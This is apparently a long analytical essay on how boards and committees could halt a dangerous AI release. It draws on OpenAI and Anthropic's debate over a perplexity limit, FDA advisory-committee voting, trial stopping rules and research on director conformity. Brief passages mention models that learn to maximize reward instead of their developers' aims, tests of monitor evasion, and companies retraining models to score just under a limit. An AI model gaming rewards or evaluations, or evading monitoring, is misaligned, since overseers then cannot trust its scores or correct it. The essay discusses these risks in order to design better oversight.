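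Pachocki wanted companies to commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the scores at which abilities appeared. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expected further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but didn't know what they would be.

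A limit like this could be a good focal signal. Companies can set it in advance as a single number and test a model against it before the model has learned to do anything useful for customers. A director would only have to point out that the score had reached the limit, without accusing colleagues of building something dangerous. If rivals had adopted the same limit, the director would also have some reason to expect them to stop there.

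Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit on its own. It covers only pretraining. Models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks and can greatly improve their abilities while barely changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported his comparison of four OpenAI models, using a capability index that combines many tests:

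| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also argued that companies could manipulate the score once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, since badly designed rewards can teach them to maximize the reward instead of doing what their developers want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another worry from Anthropic's reply, that companies would use the time to find better training methods.

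But an imperfect limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models with downloadable weights and equal perplexity, capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

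The biggest problem for coordination may be that the companies' scores aren't comparable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The score also depends on how a model divides text into pieces, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit of 0.7 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a director at one company couldn't tell whether the other had reached it. Companies could fix much of this by having an outside body test every model on the same secret text, with a score that doesn't depend on how the text is divided.

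Kaplan preferred a mixture of measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a waiting period before internal use. Such a mixture would probably track danger better, but it would give companies more to argue about. If a model passes two tests and fails a third, its developer can say the failed one matters least. OpenAI also wants perplexity used alongside other evaluations, so the two companies' positions are fairly close. But each has reason to prefer a limit that its competitor would reach first, and they could fail to agree on a limit even if both sincerely want one.

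### Who at Anthropic can say no

If Anthropic reached such a limit, someone there would still have to stop the model. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

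These powers determine who sits on the board, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the board make that decision. If management decides, the trust's main recourse is to replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the managers. That would probably take far too long to stop a release only days away. OpenAI's directors also had the power to change the company's leadership in 2023, but it worked poorly even for the purpose they used it for.

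If the board votes on a release by simple majority and the founders' three directors want to go ahead, the trust's four directors can stop it only if they all agree. OpenAI's four directors faced the same arithmetic when they dismissed Altman, so each of the trust's directors should back a halt only if its success is worth more than three times the loss from a failed attempt. That loss may be fairly small for them because the founders can't vote them out, although the trustees can. Frazier called relying on five people's character "a gamble of sorts". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have helped protect the company's mission or made the trustees less independent.

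Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its work affects. On safety questions, the directors of OpenAI's commercial company may consider only the mission. An Anthropic director therefore has a legitimate legal argument, which an OpenAI director lacks, for opposing a halt because a rival would take the market.

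Nothing public indicates that the board or the trust ordered the November delay. Amodei, who runs the company, wrote that "we" had decided on it, so the delay is better evidence of management's willingness to pause than of whether anyone could force it to.

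## Medical committees: voting order and preset stopping limits

Of the AI boards described so far, only Axon's ethics board has a public vote on a product. Medical committees have recorded thousands of votes, many with full transcripts, so researchers can check whether how a vote is conducted affects the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks advisory committees to vote on new drugs and medical devices. Clinical trials have monitoring boards, which review the results every few months and can recommend stopping a trial early. Many of these boards agree in advance how bad the results must be before they consider stopping.

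### Voting in turn

The FDA calls an advisory committee when a decision is unusually hard. About eleven outside experts, mostly doctors and scientists, spend a day discussing the evidence in public and then vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Their votes don't bind the FDA, but it follows a majority recommendation 82% of the time and a unanimous one 97% of the time, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by the management researchers Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou.

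Until 2007, committee members voted aloud, one after another around the table. In 1999 a committee voted on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later because of heart risks. The chair asked Dr. Katona to start, and Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes this exchange from the transcript.

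Early votes can sway later ones because they contain information. Suppose each of eleven members judges a drug correctly 80% of the time, which is close to Newham and Midjord's estimate for real members, and that good and bad drugs are equally common. The first two members vote yes. The third thinks the answer is no, but votes yes because two colleagues' judgments outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third vote, so they are in the same position as the third and also vote yes, as does everyone after them. If the first two members were mistaken, the committee unanimously approves a bad drug.

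Sometimes the first two members disagree and a later pair starts the run instead. Counting those cases, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 1% if all eleven relied on their own judgment. Every member in this example is honest, unafraid and making a sensible guess, but the committee ends up using the knowledge of very few people.

Members may also defer to colleagues because they seem more expert or because disagreeing with them is unpleasant. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, found an example in the transcript of a 2003 committee vote on whether it could dismiss a side effect of the lung drug Ariflo as a safety concern. One member thought everyone should be answering no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", on condition that there was follow-up. All twelve members voted yes. If the member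 had not given this reason, the vote would have looked like sincere agreement.

### The change in 2007

The FDA switched to simultaneous voting in the summer of 2007. Urfalino and Costa date the change to 30 July, while Chan and Markou, who checked the transcripts, date it to 1 August. The FDA published its draft guidance, *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2007), that November and the final version (2008) the following August.

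The FDA said it made the change because sequential voting risked "momentum", with members following the votes before theirs, perhaps without realizing it. It also worried that comments during the vote could change what later members thought they were voting on. Under the new procedure, members finish the discussion, vote simultaneously by raising hands or pressing buttons, and then hear each person's vote read aloud. They can explain their votes afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call this "secret-public" voting.

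The FDA was also under pressure over conflicts of interest. In February 2005 a joint committee narrowly supported letting Vioxx back on the market and keeping a similar drug, Bextra, on sale. The New York Times then found that ten of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Critics already suspected that the committees were too accommodating to the industry. Simultaneous voting gave a doubtful minority a better chance to express its view.

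### How much the order mattered

Unanimous votes became less common after the change:

| Study | Questions voted on | Unanimous when voting in turn | Unanimous when voting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newham and Midjord | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |
| Urfalino and Costa | 121 | 45% | 36% |

The three studies cover many of the same meetings, so their findings are not independent. Unanimous votes also don't prove that members followed each other, because experts who read the same data often agree.

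Newham and Midjord tried to separate the two explanations. They analyzed 10,466 individual votes from 1996 to 2014 using a statistical model in which some members rely only on their own judgment while others also consider earlier votes. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how accurate and cautious members are on their own. They then used the exact order of the sequential votes to estimate how much members had followed each other.

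They concluded that about half of the members were open to influence, but only about 9% of votes cast in turn were "herd votes", meaning the member would otherwise have voted the other way. That is roughly one vote per question on a committee of eleven. One vote rarely changes the result when the average majority is above 80%, as it was under both procedures, but it could easily decide the outcome on the imaginary committee of five, where a halt needs three votes.

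Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). Newham and Midjord suggest that attending often makes people harder to sway. This is a concern for AI boards that bring in an outside expert for a single review, since that expert may be the most likely to go along with the others.

Chan and Markou think most of the fall in unanimity came from better discussion before the vote. Members who vote simultaneously can't hear their colleagues' votes and explanations first, so they have to ask for that information beforehand. The researchers analyzed transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found that after the switch to simultaneous voting, members discussed a wider range of topics, shared speaking time more equally and put more questions to each other by name. They estimate that this broader discussion accounts for just over half of the fall in unanimity.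 The rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

Committees also seem to have made fewer bad recommendations. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those voted on under the old procedure were later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 3.4% under the new one. The committees hadn't become stricter, since they recommended a slightly larger share of drugs under the new procedure. But these percentages come from only eleven withdrawn drugs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant once Chan and Markou allowed for how long each drug had been on sale. The evidence on new safety warnings was stronger. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, 33% of those voted on under the old procedure later received one, compared with 9% under the new.

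Every committee changed procedure at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period, and drug trials may also have improved. Chan and Markou controlled for changes in membership and got similar results using only the three years on either side of the change, but they can't rule out other causes.

Urfalino and Costa's results suggest a smaller effect. Unanimity fell from 45% of the 38 votes before the change to 36% of the 83 votes after it, but a drop of that size could easily be chance in such a small sample. The share of votes with a majority of at least three quarters hardly changed, from 69% to 71%. So a few more members may have dissented without affecting many outcomes. Urfalino and Costa also found only 15 cases of members openly switching their votes under the old system, ten of them in a single repeat vote.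 These switches usually followed renewed discussion or a colleague's comments, and none changed which side won. Members who silently changed their minds before voting would not appear in this count.

Urfalino and Costa think the end of spoken voting mattered at least as much as the end of voting in turn. Members used to say things like "yes, but only for children", and the chair counted that as a yes. In 2005 the committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return, but four of the 17 had attached conditions. Without those four, the result would have been 13 to 15. An AI committee could have the same problem if a member says "release it, but only to vetted customers". With simultaneous voting, the committee has to write such a condition into the question beforehand or hold a separate vote on it.

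Who speaks first may still matter when members vote together. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined a panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether they voted in turn or simultaneously. This is the opposite of what simple herding predicts. But the study included only divided votes, so it left out any meeting where everyone had followed the first speakers. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024) found that discussion made FDA panels significantly more accurate, but changing the discussion rules or the membership didn't improve results in every case.

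### Simultaneous votes and the fear of objecting alone

Simultaneous voting stops members from following each other, but a doubter still doesn't know whether anyone else will object. Three of the five committee members doubt the model, and each doubter knows which two members want to release it. As in the earlier stag hunt, a doubter gains 3 from a successful halt and loses 2 from a failed objection. Suppose each doubter thinks there is a 60% chance that each of the remaining two members also has doubts.

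If the three vote in turn, the first doubter needs both of the others to vote for a halt, which has a 36% chance. At those odds, voting for a halt would lose 0.2 on average, so the first doubter votes for release. The others would have followed an objection, and the second doubter would have needed only one more ally and gained 1 on average by joining. If all three vote at once, each faces the same 36% chance, so none of them objects.

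An anonymous poll before the formal vote would help more. If the poll shows three doubters, each of them learns that a halt can pass, and nobody has had to reveal their view. The FDA never seriously considered secret ballots for its committees, because it wants the public to know what each expert thinks.

Whether secrecy helps also depends on what might be influencing the voter. Urfalino and Costa draw on a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret ballot protects people who depend on someone who could punish them for their vote, but it makes no difference to people who gain from the result. So it would help a committee member if the executive who wants the launch also decides whether to renew that member's contract. If a member owns shares in the company, secrecy only makes it harder for others to notice the conflict of interest. An anonymous poll followed by a named vote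 would give the member awaiting renewal some protection without hiding how the shareholder finally voted.

One disadvantage of public votes is that members may vote in their own interest instead of using their evidence. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* argues that this can happen when a single vote rarely decides the outcome and members care about having personally voted correctly. An FDA adviser may favor rejection mainly to avoid having supported a drug that later kills people, while someone inside an AI company may favor release mainly to avoid having delayed a successful product.

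The FDA has also debated whether its committees should vote at all. Its former commissioner Robert Califf wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes" and put more emphasis on discussion, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. In February 2024, other FDA officials defended voting because it makes the committees' views clear (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). That clarity is valuable to a board considering a halt, because three people who have each expressed "some concerns" in a long discussion may still not know that they agree.

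### How a stopping limit works

A monitoring board has to decide whether a difference between the treated patients and the control group is real or due to chance. The usual standard gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a treatment has no effect. But a board that applies this standard at each of five reviews will have a false alarm in about 14% of such trials, because each review is another chance for one.

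In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed stopping limits that are very strict at first and relax as data accumulate. The limits apply to a score called *Z*, the difference between the groups divided by the difference that chance would typically produce. If two equally large groups have *a* and *b* cases of a disease, *Z* is roughly (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*). For five evenly spaced reviews and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit at review *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

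Suppose a trial adds 100 cases of heart disease between reviews:

| Review | Cases so far | Limit for *Z* | Smallest split that crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 73 to 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 273 to 227 |

The limit is a gap of 46 cases between the groups at every review. At the first review, one group would need almost three times as many cases as the other, which would almost never happen by chance. A 60 to 40 split at that point would worry most people but wouldn't cross the limit. By the last review, a gap of 46 cases is only a 20% difference.

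### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormone pills prevent heart disease in women past menopause, as many doctors then believed. In one of its trials, 16,608 women took either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The director of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the government body that sponsored the trial, appointed an independent board to monitor it.

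In *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (2007), Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues describe how the board decided on its stopping limits. They were the trial's own statisticians and government overseers, so they were partly explaining their own work. They gave board members imaginary results for a trial about two thirds complete, some better than expected and some worse. Each member said whether they would stop, would continue or couldn't decide. This was partly to show members how their colleagues thought, and the statisticians then designed limits to match the board's judgment.

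The answers depended mostly on heart disease, the main hoped-for benefit, and breast cancer, the main feared harm. The final plan had 15 reviews, one every six months, with O'Brien-Fleming limits for each disease. It allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit and a 10% chance of wrongly finding a harm, since healthy volunteers need more protection from harm than from missing a benefit. The plan assigned the full 10% to breast cancer and divided another 10% among seven other harms, including heart disease and stroke, so crossing the limits for those seven took stronger evidence.

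The pills might prevent some diseases and cause others, so the plan also had a global index. For each woman, it counted the first event to occur from a list that included heart disease, stroke, blood clots in the lungs, several cancers, hip fracture and death from other causes. The board would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its limit and the global index had a *Z* below −1, where negative scores meant that women on hormones were doing worse. The index treated a hip fracture and a stroke as equally bad, which is debatable, but it gave the members one agreed way to weigh benefits against harms.

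By 1998 the board saw, unexpectedly, that women on hormones were having more heart disease, strokes and blood clots than women on the placebo. The plan's formulas gave little weight to early differences because its designers had assumed that the pills would take years to have their full effect. The board also asked for ordinary, unweighted scores. By early 2000 these had passed −1.96 for heart disease and stroke, which would count as significant in a single test. No disease had crossed its stopping limit, but the global index had crossed its own.

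The board recommended warning the participants but continuing the trial, and in 2001 it recommended a second warning. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* explains that the balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. In *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative*, the board's own account, Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues report that members spent several years deliberating about what to recommend. So the early harm was a dilemma for them even though it had not crossed a stopping limit.

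In April 2002 the score for breast cancer reached −3.19, well past its limit of −2.32, and the global index also pointed to overall harm. The board met on 31 May and unanimously recommended stopping the trial, but it recommended continuing a parallel trial of estrogen alone. Speroff reports in *WHI Trial Arm With E/P Finds An Increase In Breast Cancer* that both recommendations became public on 9 July. The institute followed the recommendation to stop, ending the trial about three years early.

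Later evidence supports the board on breast cancer. Over the long term, women who had taken the combined pills had a 28% higher rate of invasive breast cancer than women on the placebo, according to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*. Women who had taken estrogen alone had a 21% lower rate. The institute also stopped the estrogen trial, in 2004, mainly because women taking estrogen had more strokes and the trial was unlikely to show protection against heart disease.

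### What the limit did for the board

The board argued about how much harm was too much before it knew what the trial would show, so a member could push for a strict limit for breast cancer without attacking anyone's results or asking anyone to give up a treatment that seemed to work. The board did not formally approve the plan until early 1998, after its first official review, but the plan had been nearly final for a year.

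An AI committee could do the same before its company trains a model. The head of safety might ask all five members to write down what they would do if the next model helped with 30% of malicious-software requests and a fix would take six weeks. If four answer "delay", all five learn this months before anyone has a launch date to protect. Discovering that agreement would be harder on the day of the release. A member who later changes their mind will at least have to explain why.

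The limit also works as a focal signal, like the Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework. All members see the same score next to a number they have already accepted, and the plan puts stopping on the agenda, so nobody has to be the first to call the result alarming.

The hormone board's case is modest evidence that a preset limit helps. After deliberating about heart disease for years, the board reached a unanimous recommendation within about two months of the breast cancer result. That may be partly because the result was so far past the limit that the members would have agreed without one. The case also doesn't show that a limit fixed a coordination failure, because there is no sign that fear kept the board quiet before 2002. Its members were outside experts with no product to sell, and when the early results worried them, they asked for new statistics and had participants warned.

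### When limits fail

A limit can also make it easier to continue, because anyone worried about a result just short of it has to explain why the board should ignore its own plan. Women in the hormone trial kept taking the pills for about two years after the first warning, and the investigators told them that the board had recommended continuing. The board's response was still better than nothing, because participants could decide whether to stay. An AI company could take a similar middle step, such as warning customers or restricting access, when a score is worrying but below the limit.

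The heart results also show that preset limits can work badly for harms nobody expected. The board had expected breast cancer, and the limit for it worked. It had expected the pills to protect the heart, so its plan discounted early heart problems and set a stricter limit for them. The plan included deaths from other causes to catch unforeseen dangers, but that would miss an unexpected harm that rarely kills. A committee overseeing an AI model might similarly set careful limits on help with hacking and biological weapons but have none for a new kind of deception.

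Boards also treat limits as guidance. Under the hormone plan, the board had to consider stopping but could decide for itself, and Anderson and colleagues defend this because trials usually depart from their designers' assumptions. This discretion is more dangerous when the people using it want to launch. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training when competition made stopping look like too great a disadvantage, and OpenAI had to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed while preparing to release one.

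People can also game a limit by choosing what to measure. In the hormone trial, weighted and unweighted scores gave different results for the same heart data. The trial's statisticians had an innocent reason for the weights, but an AI company could choose a test its model does well on, or retrain the model on similar questions until it scores just under the limit. An outside tester with secret questions would make this harder, but wouldn't help with dangers the test doesn't cover.

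### What AI release decisions lack

The hormone trial randomly assigned women to a hormone group or a control group, so if many more women in the hormone group developed breast cancer, the pills were the likely cause. When a company releases an AI model to everyone at once, there is no control group. If online fraud then rises by 10%, the model may be responsible, but so may a rival's model or a new kind of scam.

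AI boards also have no agreed outcome to count. A diagnosis of invasive breast cancer means much the same thing at every clinic, but AI companies mostly have test scores, and people disagree about how those scores relate to real-world harm. The boards have no accepted equivalent of the global index either, so a committee would have to decide how many successful cyberattacks would outweigh a useful improvement in medical research. Its members might disagree about that even with perfect information.

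The treatment in a trial also stays the same for years, while a company may replace its model within months. By the time a board had enough data on one version, most customers could be using the next. Doctors can tell participants to stop taking a pill, but a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

Companies could fix some of this by releasing a model gradually. If they chose at random which customers got it first, they could compare those customers with the ones still waiting and set a stopping limit for common problems, such as fraud complaints or accidental deletion of files. Keeping the two groups separate would be difficult when one customer's use of the model affects other people. This approach would not work for a rare catastrophe, such as a large cyberattack or an engineered disease, because even one case would be too many. In the example with five reviews,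 the board stops the trial only after 46 extra cases.

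## Pay, position and peer pressure: evidence from company boards and experiments

The outside experts who monitored the hormone trial had no product to sell, but members of a company's oversight board often depend on the company's product through their pay, their shares or an executive's goodwill. They also have to get along with their colleagues at the next meeting. Either pressure can keep a member with doubts quiet, and the minutes do not show which one did.

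Malenko, who studies how company boards make decisions, distinguishes two problems. Some directors want different things from shareholders because they have ties to management or owners. Others are completely independent but still reluctant to disagree with the prevailing view in the boardroom. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### Three reasons for the same silence

Suppose the three doubters on the imaginary committee of five each have a different reason to stay quiet. The head of safety's contract is up for renewal by the executive who wants the launch, the lawyer owns shares that would fall if the launch slipped, and the professor dislikes being the odd one out. The first two reasons are institutional incentives, and the third is social pressure. They should respond differently to three changes:

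| Doubter | If the ballot becomes secret | If a colleague objects first | If pay or position changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, who dislikes standing apart | Votes to halt | Votes to halt | Stays silent |
| Lawyer, who owns shares | Stays silent | Stays silent | Votes to halt after selling the shares |
| Head of safety, who wants a new contract | Votes to halt | May vote to halt | Votes to halt if the term is fixed |

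A halt needs three votes. Either a secret ballot or a change in pay and position produces only two on its own. A committee that tried only one remedy would still release the model and might wrongly conclude that the remedy had no effect.

The lawyer loses money only if the halt succeeds. If a delay would cost the lawyer $50,000 and the lawyer's vote has a 20% chance of deciding the matter, voting for a halt costs $10,000 on average. If the release is certain to go ahead, the same vote costs nothing. The professor faces a social penalty for objecting whatever the outcome, and it is largest when everyone else supports the release. So a member who objects only when it can't change the result probably has a conflict of interest, while one who objects only when others do probably has first-mover fear.

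Researchers rarely get to change a real board's ballots and pay separately, so the evidence comes from several imperfect substitutes.

### Israeli directors on flat fees

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) analyzed the full minutes of 402 board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Apart from some salaried chairs, directors earned at most a flat fee of $185 to $350 per meeting. In practice, their reappointment didn't depend on their own performance or the company's.

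These directors stood to gain or lose little money from any decision, but they hardly ever opposed the chief executive. They rejected a proposal, wholly or partly, in 2.5% of decisions and voted unanimously about 97% of the time. The chief executive attended virtually every meeting and nearly always gave the board a single option to approve or reject.

Directors disagreed much more during discussion. The minutes show directors arguing for a minority view, failing to persuade the others, and then voting with the majority. In one meeting, a board wanted to cut the annual budget substantially. The chief executive replied that he saw this as close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved his budget. At another company, the directors refused to approve the original proposal for a similar budget.

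Pay can't explain much of this silence. Social pressure might, but some directors may have changed their minds or seen no point in casting a losing vote. A seat also brought status and contacts that could lead to better-paid work elsewhere, so directors had some career reason to seem agreeable.

The directors also resisted in quieter ways. They asked for more information on 8% of the issues they discussed, much like OpenAI's safety committee, which delayed models more often with questions than with formal requests. At one company, where operations had been deteriorating for months, the directors agreed among themselves that the chief executive wasn't the right person, and some told him so. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. The board's part in his departure would not appear in a count of votes.

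### Chinese directors who voted no

The record from China is much larger, because its securities regulator has required listed companies since 2004 to disclose independent directors' dissenting votes, with names and reasons. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Such dissent occurred at only about 0.6% of board meetings.

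In about two thirds of these cases the dissenter was alone, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway. The typical board had nine directors, of whom three were independent, so the independent directors couldn't block a proposal even if all three voted against it. More support from other independent directors would have made dissent more comfortable but would rarely have changed the outcome.

Jiang and colleagues compared independent directors who had voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain who dissented. Directors in China serve three-year terms and can serve at most two in a row at one company, so only first-term directors can hope for reappointment. On these proposals, an average of 34% of directors dissented, and first-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors. The difference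 remained after the researchers accounted for industry experience.

This is good evidence that position matters, because both kinds of director had the same colleagues. But a second-term director has also had longer to get to know those colleagues, which might make disagreement easier.

Companies reappointed 45% of first-term directors who dissented and 56% of their colleagues who had voted yes. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their term ended (11% compared with 7%). But over the next three years, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than their colleagues did. Very roughly, an 11-point drop in the chance of reappointment is equivalent to losing 0.11 of a seat, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. Still, a dissenter risks a seat at a company they already know and has to rely on strangers for a new one. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect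 reputation?*, however, reports that vigilant directors in China lost more directorships and weren't rewarded in the long run.

Among professions, lawyers were the most likely to dissent, perhaps because they understood the legal risk best, and the heads of other companies were the least likely. Directors also dissented less if they had a social tie to the company's chair, chief executive or owner, such as a shared home province, military unit or former employer. That looks like social pressure, though these directors might also trust the boss more or owe the boss their seat.

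Managers also adapt to their directors. When Jiang and colleagues compared directors across different boards, the gap between first and second terms disappeared. They attribute this to managers keeping doubtful proposals away from directors who are willing to object. If an AI board has never ordered a halt, it might be timid, or management might be withdrawing risky models before the board sees them.

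### Fines, bans and resignations

A cleaner test of incentives would change the penalty directors expect for negligence without changing anything else about their boards. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring*, tracing 19,209 independent Chinese directors through the boards they had shared. After the regulator fined a director for negligence or banned them from the market, directors who were connected to that person, but not to the company involved, became about twice as likely to vote against management. The effect lasted several years.

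Ding and colleagues compared them with unconnected directors in the same years, under the same laws. Votes were public throughout, so a change in secrecy can't explain the difference. The penalty had come to seem more real to the connected directors. The effect was stronger between directors of the same gender or with similar professional backgrounds, so people seem to learn about legal risk partly through those they identify with. But across the whole sample, at least one director dissented on only 0.27% of proposals, so doubling that rate would still leave almost every vote unanimous.

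Dissenting also gave directors some protection from penalties. At companies that the regulator sanctioned, 44% of independent directors received a penalty. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. The regulator tended to treat all the independent directors on a board alike if any of them had dissented, so a silent director could benefit from a colleague's objection. This creates a volunteer's dilemma, in which each director hopes that somebody else will object. A regulator could avoid it by giving credit only to directors who objected by name.

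Heavy liability can drive directors to resign. In November 2021 a court in Guangzhou held five independent directors partly liable for a fraud at Kangmei Pharmaceutical because they had signed off on false financial reports. Each had to pay more than 100 million yuan ($15.7 million), according to Caixin's *Time to Overhaul the Independent Director System* (2021). That is about 1,900 times the average annual fee in Jiang and colleagues' earlier sample. Within ten days, independent directors had resigned from at least 20 listed companies, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021).

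Some of those who left may have been careless directors whom shareholders were better off without. But a careful person might also refuse to risk ruin for a modest fee. An AI company would have the same trouble recruiting outside experts if each were personally liable for everything a model did.

### Asch's lines and the value of one ally

Social pressure is easier to study in a laboratory, where nobody's job is at stake. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine college students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working with the experimenter, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student answered near the end.

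| Condition | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No group pressure | Under 1% |
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Seven opponents | 37.1% |
| Unanimous majority broken by someone whose answer was even further off | 9% |

In the main series of Solomon Asch's experiments, 123 students judged the lengths of lines after hearing the rest of a group unanimously give the wrong answer. Under this pressure they answered wrongly 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never went along with the majority. Increasing the majority beyond three people made little difference, so a lone dissenter on a committee of five, who faces four opponents, would already be exposed to the full effect.

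One ally who gave correct answers cut the errors to a quarter of their usual level. Even a dissenter who was more wrong than the majority reduced errors a great deal (last row of the table), without giving the student any useful information about the lines. So the ally seems to have helped mainly by breaking the unanimity.

When an ally supported the student for six rounds and then joined the majority, the student's errors jumped to about the level of students who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left for an appointment with the dean. A board member who privately promises to back an objection and then votes with management may therefore do more damage than one who misses the meeting.

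When Asch had some students record their answers privately, conformity fell substantially, according to allaboutpsychology's *Would You Go Along With The Crowd*. This is what the table of three doubters predicts for someone like the professor. But some of Asch's students had gone along despite suspecting that the group was wrong, while others had decided that they must be wrong themselves. A secret ballot can free the first kind of student, but the second would probably still write down the group's answer.

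In an early study by Richard Crutchfield, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Among people who thought others had agreed, the figure was 58%. Their answers were anonymous, but the samples were small. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes this study and reports its own repeat of Asch's experiment with 202 students in Bern. Each student sat with five people working with the experimenters. Students who were not paid for accuracy gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with an average of 25% in Bond and Smith's meta-analysis of 44 close replications.

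Franzen and Mader paid half of their students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which reduced errors by about a quarter, to 25%. Most of the effect of peer pressure remained. Only six francs depended on the rounds where the group was wrong, so a larger payment might have reduced errors further.

Money may even backfire on hard questions. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues, a $20 prize for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. When people can't tell which answer is right, copying the others is a reasonable way to try to win the prize. Judging whether a model is too dangerous to release is much harder than comparing lines, so penalizing board members for being wrong could make them follow each other more. It would be safer to penalize them for negligence, such as approving a release without reading the test results.

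The participants in these experiments were strangers, mostly students, who risked little more than embarrassment. Directors know each other and may fear a lasting quarrel, but they are also used to arguing, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many directors would give in. The effect of an ally seems more likely to apply to boards, since breaking unanimity should matter there too.

### When every doubter feels alone

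A false majority can arise on a real board without anyone faking it, through pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately disagree with something but wrongly believe that the others support it. Each takes the others' silence as agreement and stays silent too.

In the 1990s, a small public health group in Denver wanted to provide clean needles to drug users, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. After the city council refused to make this legal, one outspoken board member proposed doing it anyway. The other eight were uncomfortable with breaking the law but sat through months of planning meetings without saying so. One of them, Mary Seawell, recalled, "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did." When she spoke up, several others quickly agreed.

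By her account, this passes the first two of the three tests. Members privately agreed and spoke up once they weren't alone, and the board had the power to drop the plan. But speaking up had a downside, because the dispute that followed eventually led to the group's end.

Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized public companies. When a company was doing badly, outside directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if nobody else was voicing any, and the company carried on with its poor strategy. Surveys can reveal these unspoken doubts, whereas minutes record only what people said.

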